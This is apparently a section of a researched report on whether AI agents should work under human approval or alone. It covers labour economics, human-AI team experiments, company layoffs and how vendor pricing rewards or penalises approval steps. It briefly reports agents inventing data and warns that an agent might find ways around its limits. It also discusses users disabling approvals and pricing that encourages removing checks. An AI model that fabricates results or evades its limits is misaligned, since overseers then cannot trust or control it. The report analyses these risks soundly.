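*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), makes a detailed version of this case. The two claims about performance should interest any employer. The claim about expertise matters mainly to workers and governments, because it gives an employer no reason to choose augmentation when automation is cheaper.

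### How reliable an agent has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly because nobody is there to correct it, while a collaboration tool can be far from perfect and still be useful. A laser level, for example, helps a contractor build a squarer frame even though it can't build anything by itself.

Wang, Shao and colleagues compared the AI agents of 2025 with human workers in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). They hired 48 freelancers for 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo, and recorded their screens. Fitting AI into their usual way of working made the freelancers 24.3% faster, but handing work over to AI made them 17.7% slower, largely because they then had to check and debug it. Agents working alone were at least 88.3% faster than the freelancers and cost at least 90.4% less, but their work was worse and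 they sometimes invented data. The freelancers chose their own tools, so differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap between the two ways of using AI.

The "almost flawlessly" standard is too strict as a general rule, though. The shop's refund agent makes mistakes, but checking its small refunds costs more than it saves.

The claim about collaboration overstates the benefits of working with AI. Reviewing an unreliable model's work can cost more than the model saves, as it did with GPT-4o in OpenAI's estimate. Unlike a tool such as a laser level, an agent also recommends a course of action, and people follow bad recommendations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

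As agents become more reliable, it remains true that AI is useful before it can work alone, but this applies to fewer tasks. When errors are rare, fewer checks are worth their cost, so supervision should last longest where mistakes are expensive.

Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that machines would soon exceed all human capabilities. But agents have improved so quickly on the Remote Labor Index that an employer who designs a job around correcting an agent's mistakes may have to redesign it within a year or two. Even when the stakes are high, keeping a person in the loop is justified only if that person improves the result.

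### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is a difference in performance, measured in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An employer who cared only about the measured results would therefore, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

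The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better. One team ran the same experimental design on different tasks and got both results. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

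Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision, much as an approver does with an agent. If their explanation is right, an approver adds the least value when the agent is better at the task than they are, which is also when the employer is most tempted to rely on the agent.

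Human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between options. They lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creative work, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These experiments predate current agents, and most of them didn't involve generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so combinations have not clearly become worse. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each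 stage.

The same pattern appears in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalyses data from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

Recent experiments with agents are more favourable to combining people and AI, but their designs explain some of the difference. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found that 45 experienced programmers solved 18.89% of a set of coding problems by themselves and 31.11% with an agent, while models alone solved 0.67%. However, it included a type of problem only if every leading model tested failed on at least 90% of its examples, and it added tedious work to slow down people without AI. The result shows that people and agents need each other on some problems, but not that such problems are common.

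*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a less artificial comparison, a data-science contest in which 29 teams had ten days to work on 17 challenges, such as predicting insurance fraud, using any AI tools they liked. The organisers then ran three agents on the same challenges without human help, and the agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. The organisers emphasise that people working with AI produced the best results, but the agents beat most of the teams with ten minutes per challenge. Some teams scored badly because they skipped challenges, and the organisers had built the data to reward specialist knowledge, so the contest favours neither side as clearly as its ranking suggests.

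People working with AI do not always outperform people working without it. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. It also describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers, working on their own projects with early-2025 tools, took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be at least 20% faster. In an industry trial reported in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers with little experience of agents tried several tasks with and without one. Using an agent matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one task, a repetitive calculation. By the second day the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed, but the gap in whether the code worked mostly had not.

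Dividing the work may help more than having a person judge the agent's output. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues had suspected this in 2024, but only three of their experiments tested it. The 2026 finding is a correlation, and researchers who divide work carefully may also design better experiments in other ways. *Tendem* (2026) describes a commercial service in which an agent does the routine steps and human experts make the harder judgements. The service beat both freelancers and AI alone on 94 tasks, but the company that offers it chose the tasks.

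A person working with an agent can do better than either alone, but an employer can't assume it. It is most likely when the person knows something the agent doesn't, or does a part of the work that the agent does badly. A company that always pairs people with agents may not notice when the pairing stops helping, because it never sees how the same jobs would have gone otherwise. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random selection of jobs with only the person or only the agent, and keeping the pairing only if it beats both.

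### Five kinds of technological change

Good performance doesn't ensure good wages. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that expertise commands high pay only if someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, whereas a controller needs years of training.

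They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To identify these technologies, they sort technological change into five kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | Value of expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
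| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | Device that measures blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: workers do things nobody did before | Fibre-optic networks in buildings | Rises | Yes |

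"Labour-augmenting" is narrower here than "augmentation" in the wider debate, which also covers helping people take on new tasks.

Better tools can hurt workers because higher output lowers prices. Suppose an electric cable stripper lets electricians wire a building in half the time. If cheaper wiring leads customers to order 50% more of it, the trade needs only three quarters as many hours as before. Fibre-optic networks, by contrast, gave electricians new work that required training few people had. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. They count only the creation of new kinds of work as clearly good for workers, because it raises demand for expertise without taking work from anyone who already has it.

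They illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would no longer need certified mechanics, so the pay would fall.

The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant analyzes photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and completes the paperwork. A trained mechanic still makes the repair and can now handle rarer faults. The tool also helps junior mechanics do work that used to require a veteran, so veterans may face more competition. AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Very few people do that job yet, so the retrained mechanics don't displace anyone.

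With the Automator, a person carries out every repair by hand, and the airline could also require that person to approve every step. This human-in-the-loop design would still destroy the value of the mechanic's training. A design therefore protects the value of expertise only if the job requires what only a trained person knows, not merely a person's involvement.

### Bargaining power and the Turing Trap

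In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that building machines to imitate people makes those people replaceable, and that replaceable workers lose their bargaining power with employers and eventually in politics. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money. But the recipients would contribute nothing that the owners needed, so they would have little leverage if the owners later wanted to stop paying. They would be trapped without power and with no way to regain it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe a similar future in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value. They think the central problem would be keeping democracy stable once most adults could no longer earn much from their work.

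Brynjolfsson's argument is partly about who owns knowledge. An employer can't take what a worker knows and sell it, so the worker can ask for a share of what that knowledge produces. Once the same knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner controls it.

This is a problem for some of the tools that supporters of augmentation recommend. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an assistant that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers, which has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. The company trained the tool on reports its engineers had written. The engineers still correct its recommendations, but Schneider now owns a version of some of their knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for these workers, but concede that it could also enable more people to do the work.

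Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. He imagines that the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pottery, but no modern medicine, because most of the economy's growth since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against automating only what people already do, but it is weaker against agents that could invent new products, which the thought experiment doesn't consider.

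His modern example is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested. Acemoglu and colleagues' own figures support the complaint about Amazon. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because most people could learn the work quickly. Workers who are easy to replace with other people have little bargaining power, even if no machine can do their jobs.

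### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of "pro-worker" contains two conflicting requirements. A pro-worker tool has to expand what workers can do, which makes expertise more widespread, but it also has to make that expertise more valuable, which normally depends on scarcity.

Gans then applies the same reasoning to education, which counts as expertise-levelling because it gives people skills that others already have. When few people could read and write, literate people did very well, and mass schooling ended their advantage. Gans argues that by the logic of the five kinds, universal education would not be clearly good for workers. He doubts that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would accept that conclusion.

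Expertise can become both more common and better paid, because the value of a skill depends on demand as well as supply. Data science barely existed as an occupation before 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000, because demand had grown along with the number of people who had the skill. A technology that creates new tasks can raise demand for expertise in the same way.

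Acemoglu and colleagues could accept that education is expertise-levelling. They call expertise-levelling ambiguous rather than harmful, and they say that technologies outside their definition may still be good for society. Mass literacy took away professional scribes' advantage, but it was still worth having. Education also does more than level expertise, because it prepares people for jobs that don't exist yet.

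This reply makes the definition consistent, but the definition is still too demanding. Suppose an AI tool lets 50% more people do a skilled job and pay in that job falls by 20%. Each veteran earns less, but the occupation's total income rises by 20%. If pay falls by 40% instead, total income falls by 10%. Someone who cares about workers in general would welcome the first outcome and worry about the second, but the five-part scheme classifies both as ambiguous.

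Acemoglu and colleagues are also inconsistent about competition. They concede that today's spacecraft trainees would be unhappy if a later version of AMT Liftoff helped newcomers catch up with them, but say this worries them less because most people dislike competition in practice. The same reasoning could apply to the veteran mechanics who lose out to juniors using the AMT Assistant.

Ride-hailing apps made knowledge of a city's streets unnecessary, which opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car and a phone. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call the technology pro-worker, although they acknowledge that it created opportunities for millions. TIME's *A Hidden Upside of AI Automation* reports an argument by Gans, Ajay Agrawal and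 Avi Goldfarb that automating a specialised skill can augment less-skilled workers and may reduce inequality. Both descriptions of the taxi trade are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether one gives more weight to existing drivers or new ones.

### What this means for the design of agents

A rule that agents should "work with people" gives a designer little guidance. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers with an assistant that advises cleaners and checks their finished work. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. A builder can't guarantee that customers will use an agent to support their staff rather than control them.

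The builder controls how the agent and the person divide the work, and that division affects who benefits. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares two field experiments. In one, an AI system advised customer-support staff during conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by up to 30% among the less experienced, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. In the other, an AI system found potential customers and 40 salespeople then tried to persuade them. The skilled salespeople gained most and enjoyed their work more, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale.

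If that pattern is general, the design that performs best may not spread the gains. Dividing the tasks between people and AI seems to improve their combined performance, but it can leave people with only the hardest work, which favours those who are already good at it. AI advice during the task helps beginners more, but it keeps people and AI working on the same decision, where people tend to worsen the results of a stronger AI.

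Either design can also reduce the number of people an employer needs, as the approval design did with the shop's clerks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to create advertisements. People paired with an agent wrote better text but chose worse images, and their advertisements performed about as well online as those made by human pairs. They also made 50% more advertisements each, so two people with agents could match the output of three people in human pairs.

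## The case for automation

Supporters of automation want agents to do whole jobs without waiting for anyone. They argue that waiting for people limits how fast and how widely an agent can work, that agents now match or beat people on many tasks, and that adding a person to such a task can make the result worse. If so, removing the person increases output, and a society can share the extra output through taxes or lower prices instead of through jobs. Employers care mainly about speed, quality and cost, while the claim about sharing matters to the people whose jobs disappear.

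### What waiting costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how a slow step limits a whole process. If a person takes up a fraction w of the total time, improving everything else can make the process at most 1 ÷ w times as fast. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, applies this to stock trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, a better program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

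Suppose the shop's agent investigates a refund in 20 seconds and a clerk approves it in two minutes. The clerk's approval takes 86% of the total time, so making the agent twice as fast shortens the process by only 7%. A customer who writes at midnight also has to wait until a clerk arrives in the morning.

The shop could handle more requests by hiring more clerks, but each refund would still take at least two minutes. At 100,000 requests a month, it would need about 21 clerks for approvals instead of two. For most businesses, the wages matter more than the delay, since few customers would notice a two-minute wait.

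Trading firms need the speed of automation, but their experience also shows its risk. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and without them a fault is hard to find before the losses mount.

### Why advisers tend to become agents

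In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate the best action and display it, and a person would decide whether to take it. Branwen calls such a system a tool AI and argues that people who use tool AIs will lose out to people who use agents.

The commercial argument for automation is that a driver mainly wants to reach the destination, so a product that does the driving is more valuable than one that gives directions. The technical argument is that an AI that learns to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult outside software, which makes it more capable. An agent can also always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as any adviser.

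This last step assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. Branwen acknowledges the assumption, but it matters a great deal, because an agent that acts when it shouldn't can do damage that an adviser can't. The technical argument also covers mostly harmless actions, such as deciding which files to read and how long to think. A company can leave those decisions to the agent and still require it to ask before it sends money. Large language models gained much of their ability by predicting text, before anyone gave them tools.

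The commercial argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Many Claude Code users had switched off manual approval before Anthropic changed the default. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift toward agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

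### AI against doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft reported one of the strongest results for AI working alone, in a paper in *Science* and an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each additional test against its cost. In a simulated case, the system can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive.

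Microsoft tested the system on 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to what an emergency department usually sees. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
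| Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| Physicians | – | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally give cases this hard to a specialist or a team, an objection 박 (2026) reports from the news site TechCrunch in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Help clearly matters, since references alone raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%. In an earlier, 2025 version of the test, 21 doctors without search engines, textbooks or colleagues scored 19.9% against the system's 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

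The emergency cases are probably a better guide to ordinary medicine than the cases published in medical journals. Journals publish cases because they are instructive, so a system that is quick to suspect rare diseases will do well on them. In a clinic, the same tendency could lead to healthy people having biopsies.

Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. In them, somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what was odd. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine or be too embarrassed to describe a symptom. The simulation ends with a diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would have received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

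The study is good evidence that AI can beat a generalist at diagnosing patients from a written record. Whole jobs are harder, and even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index fails on most freelance projects.

### When a person makes the result worse

If an AI system is right more often than its reviewer, the reviewer can still improve the result, but only by choosing well when to overrule it. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, f the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and g the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

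f × (1 − a) > g × a

If an AI is right in 83 of 100 cases and a doctor wrongly overrules 5% of its correct diagnoses, the doctor introduces about four errors. The doctor must then fix at least 24% of the AI's 17 errors to keep accuracy from falling. If the AI were right in 97 cases, the same doctor would introduce nearly five errors, so review would lower accuracy even if the doctor fixed all three of the AI's errors.

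Chess went through roughly this change. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people helped by choosing among the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The studies of clinicians discussed earlier fit the same pattern, since clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone.

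Branwen's other example, aviation, is weaker. Human error causes most airline accidents, and he doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer overall. But accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, so they can't show whether he is right.

The argument also applies less to permission prompts than to diagnoses. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may treat the wrong disease, but a developer who wrongly stops an agent from deleting a folder usually loses only a few minutes. When a mistaken refusal wastes so little time, even a mediocre reviewer of dangerous actions does little harm beyond the delay and the added wages.

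### Companies that replaced service staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, acted on this argument in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, or two thirds of its service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time staff. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) describes this in its headline as 700 dismissals, but Klarna was estimating how much work the assistant did.

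In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human, but it did not return to its old size. Siemiatkowski said the same month that the workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because Klarna had frozen hiring while employees left (格隆汇, *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%*, 2026).

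Chum reported that by August 2026 Klarna had learned that complicated cases need experts. Klarna is still automating other work. On November 17, 2026, it gave a small group of users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025 it said it would eliminate 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

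Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American business-software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of its own AI agents. Salesforce said at the time that it no longer needed to refill support engineers' jobs and had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work.

Salesforce sells these agents, so it had a reason to advertise the cut. Its agents also answer questions about its own software, which is well documented, while a bank's customers may call about fraud or a death in the family. According to the union, the bank misjudged how many calls would remain. That mistake is easy to make when a bot has been running for only a few weeks.

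Klarna and Salesforce both needed fewer people after automating but kept some, and at Klarna people handle what the agent can't. This suggests that successful automation doesn't mean replacing everyone. These headcounts don't show whether customers got good answers.

### A model of workers and solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) analyses an economy of firms in which people differ in knowledge. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems at work that they can solve. A job produces one unit of output if somebody solves its problem and nothing otherwise. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt jobs and ask for help when stuck, while more knowledgeable people become solvers, who only help.

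Each request takes up a fraction h of the time a job takes, so a solver can support n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

For example, if workers can solve 60% of problems, they ask for help with the other 40%. If h is one half, each worker uses a fifth of a solver's time, so one solver can support five workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the six people complete 4.5 jobs as a team in the time they would take to complete 3.9 working alone.

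Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, while a restricted agent can only advise. They assume more computing power than people can use. Some autonomous agents therefore work alone, and renting one costs as much as it would produce alone. Restricted agents can't produce anything alone, so some computing power goes unused and their advice is free.

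The table shows pay calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations, assuming knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is one half. The weaker AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the stronger one 85%, the levels they use in their illustrations. A wage of 1 is what someone who could solve every problem would earn working alone.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average person |
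|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Weaker AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Weaker AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Stronger AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Stronger AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

The least knowledgeable person can solve nothing alone. With free advice from the stronger AI, they complete 85% of jobs and keep all the proceeds. If that AI is autonomous, it could be doing jobs itself, so they have to pay for its time and their earnings halve. If the weaker AI is autonomous, they are worse off than with no AI, because the best solvers stop helping people and supervise agents instead.

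The most knowledgeable person prefers autonomy for the same reason. They can supervise about three and a half of the weaker agents, which together complete three and a half jobs. Renting the agents costs the value of about 1.5 jobs, which leaves the value of 2. An advice-only AI gives this person no cheap workers and competes with them at solving problems.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises, because no computing power sits idle. With the weaker AI, average pay is also higher under autonomy, but with the stronger AI it is 18% lower, and most of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers. For a government deciding whether to restrict autonomy, this matters as much as the inequality between workers that Ide and Talamàs emphasise.

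These results depend on several assumptions. One is that there is always more work than people and agents can do, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider computing power so plentiful that work runs out, in which case everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. Another assumption is that the AI in the table can't solve every problem. If it could, the most knowledgeable people would be worse off too.

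The model's assumptions about mistakes are the most important ones for choosing between agent designs. It assumes that an unsolved job produces nothing but does no damage, and that a worker always knows when to ask for help. A real agent, however, can confidently refund the wrong account. Allowing for such mistakes would reduce the output advantage of autonomy, and could reverse it where errors are expensive.

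The restricted AI also differs from an agent with a human in the loop. A refund agent that waits for approval still does most of the work, so it competes with clerks in a way that an AI adviser doesn't. Ide and Talamàs expect most real products to fall between their two extremes.

Evidence on AI advice fits the model fairly well, since less experienced customer-support staff gained the most from it. The evidence on autonomous AI is weaker. Ide and Talamàs cite a study by Berger and colleagues, which found that job postings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while postings for executives rose. But ChatGPT mostly gave advice at that time, and employers also change their hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

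### Who gains when an agent takes over a task

The model includes only one kind of knowledge, so automation in it always competes most directly with the people whose knowledge matches the AI's. Real jobs, however, combine different skills. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one task can raise the value of other people's skills.

If an AI system could diagnose patients reliably, for example, a nurse could provide treatment that now requires a doctor. Doctors would lose some of the advantage of their training, but many more people could do well-paid medical work. Agrawal and colleagues think this kind of change could raise total labour income and reduce inequality. By contrast, a tool that helps only the best surgeons would count as augmentation, yet it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

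They conclude that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks the AI takes over. This is a good reply to anyone who opposes automation in principle, but it gives the shop's clerks little reassurance. Many people can already answer refund requests, so automating that job creates few opportunities for others. The gains go to the shop's owner and perhaps, through lower prices, to its customers.

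For those clerks, the case for automation depends on sharing the gains some other way. A government could tax computing power or profits and spend the money on income support or retraining. With the stronger AI in the table, the tax would have to fall on the owners of computers, because people's wages alone are lower than under advice-only AI. Supporters of automation have shown that compensation is affordable, since there is more output to divide. But Brynjolfsson's worry about the Turing Trap applies to any such payments, and whether voters could secure and keep them is a political question.

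### The call not to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think fully autonomous agents should not be built, whatever they would produce. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examine how giving agents more control affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They acknowledge benefits, including more help for users and faster work, but find that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. They find no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides.

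Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. A person with only the faulty computer's display might have made things worse. The episode therefore supports human checks where the action is irreversible and the person has independent evidence.

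How much the call rules out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level of their five-level scale includes any agent that creates and runs new code. A coding agent in a sandbox is therefore fully autonomous on the scale but arguably not under the definition. The shop's refund agent chooses among tools that somebody else built, so it is one level below the top even if it never asks anyone for approval.

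An employer could therefore accept the definition in the text and still automate a great deal. The refund tool might pay at most $50 per request and $5,000 per day. Even if the agent approved every request, the shop would lose at most $5,000 before somebody read the day's log. The tool could also hold each payment for 24 hours so that a clerk could cancel it. A coding agent could move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for a month. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they work at any hour and don't depend on a tired person reading the prompt.

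Mitchell and colleagues ask for clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent, so they may not object to such designs. But they warn that an agent might find a way around its limits, and that individually safe actions can combine to cause harm. For example, a hundred $50 refunds to the same fraudster would each pass the cap. The limits have to be enforced by software the agent can't change, and cover totals as well as single actions.

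Undoing mistakes afterward also works only if the action is reversible and somebody notices the mistake in time. A shop can cancel a held payment, but it can't take back a customer's medical details once an agent has emailed them to a stranger. For actions that can't be undone, the owner can remove the agent's tool or keep an approval step with a reviewer who has enough information to refuse.

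## How pricing rewards keeping or removing the person

Most companies that use agents buy them from a vendor, and the vendor strongly influences how readily an agent calls for a person. The vendor's income can rise, fall or stay the same when a person steps in, depending on how it charges. Vendors mainly charge by the person, by the step, by flat subscription or by the result.

### A fee for each person

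Suppose 50 people at the online shop, including the refund clerks, use one vendor's software to answer customers. Under seat pricing, the vendor charges for each person who uses the software, so at $100 a seat per month it earns $5,000 a month. If agents take over enough work that 20 people can do the rest, the vendor earns only $2,000, even if it supplied the agents. It would have to charge $250 a seat to get back to $5,000.

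Under seat pricing, the vendor earns the same whether the shop's clerks step in on every refund or on none, as long as the shop keeps the same staff. The vendor has no reason to discourage handoffs and does better selling an agent that helps clerks than one that replaces them. Bain, a consulting firm, similarly attributes the long success of seat pricing to the way most business software created value, by making employees more productive. Once AI tools replace entry-level support staff, a price per human no longer reflects the value they create.

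When the agent fails, the shop bears the cost, because a clerk has to fix the mistake in paid time and the vendor's fee doesn't change. The vendor's risk is heavy use. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, notes that one employee may run a handful of agent tasks a month and another thousands, yet both occupy one seat. Salesforce accepts this risk in some of its plans. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists a $125 add-on per user per month that gives employees unmetered use of its agents, and a $5 licence under which the customer pays separately for what the agents do.

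### A fee for each step

Under usage pricing, the customer pays for the computing used or steps run, whether or not the work succeeds. Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action in May 2025. In one of its examples, an agent identifies a customer by email address and looks up an order, two actions that cost $0.20 in total.

A refund might take four actions: identifying the customer, finding the order, checking the returns policy and sending the money. The vendor then earns 40 cents if the agent completes the refund, whether or not the refund is correct, and 20 cents if it hands the case to a clerk halfway through. If the agent completes 60% of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, the vendor earns $3,200, and if it completes 70%, the vendor earns $3,400. The vendor therefore gains a little when fewer cases go to a clerk, because the agent takes fewer actions on a case it hands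 off.

An approval step matters even less to the vendor. By the time the agent asks for permission to pay, it has already run three of its four actions, so a refusal costs the vendor only ten cents.

The shop again pays for failure, and here the vendor can even profit from it. If the agent looks up the wrong order and has to start again, the shop pays for both attempts. Salesforce also offers a price of $2 per conversation, so repeated attempts within a conversation don't add to the bill. But the shop still pays the $2 if the agent fails and a clerk does all the work.

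Usage pricing can also make customers pay for checks. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, counts every step of an automated workflow, including conditions. According to Atlassian's *How is your automation usage calculated*, 100 users of one Jira plan share an allowance of 75,000 steps a month. A workflow with one trigger and two actions could run 25,000 times a month. Adding a condition, such as a test for whether a refund exceeds $200, cuts this to 18,750 runs. The effect is small for any single workflow, but it gives a customer near the limit a reason to remove checks.

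### Flat subscriptions and long coding runs

A flat subscription costs the same however much the agent runs. The difference from usage pricing can be large for coding agents, because a single task can last for hours.

Suppose each hour of the agent's work costs the seller $2 in computing. A developer who approves every step keeps the agent waiting, so it runs for only 20 hours a month. After switching to an automatic reviewer, the developer leaves the agent running for 100 hours a month. The table shows the seller's monthly profit or loss under two invented prices.

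| Price | 20 hours, with approvals | 100 hours, mostly unattended |
|---|---|---|
| $3 per hour of use | $20 profit | $100 profit |
| $100 flat subscription | $60 profit | $100 loss |

A seller that charges by use earns five times as much when the developer stops approving steps. With a flat subscription, the seller profits most when approval prompts slow the agent down, and long unattended runs make a profitable customer unprofitable.

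Pricing also determines who pays for failed runs. If an agent spends a night on the wrong approach, a developer on usage-based pricing pays for both that run and the second attempt. Under a flat subscription, the seller pays for the computing, but the developer still loses the time.

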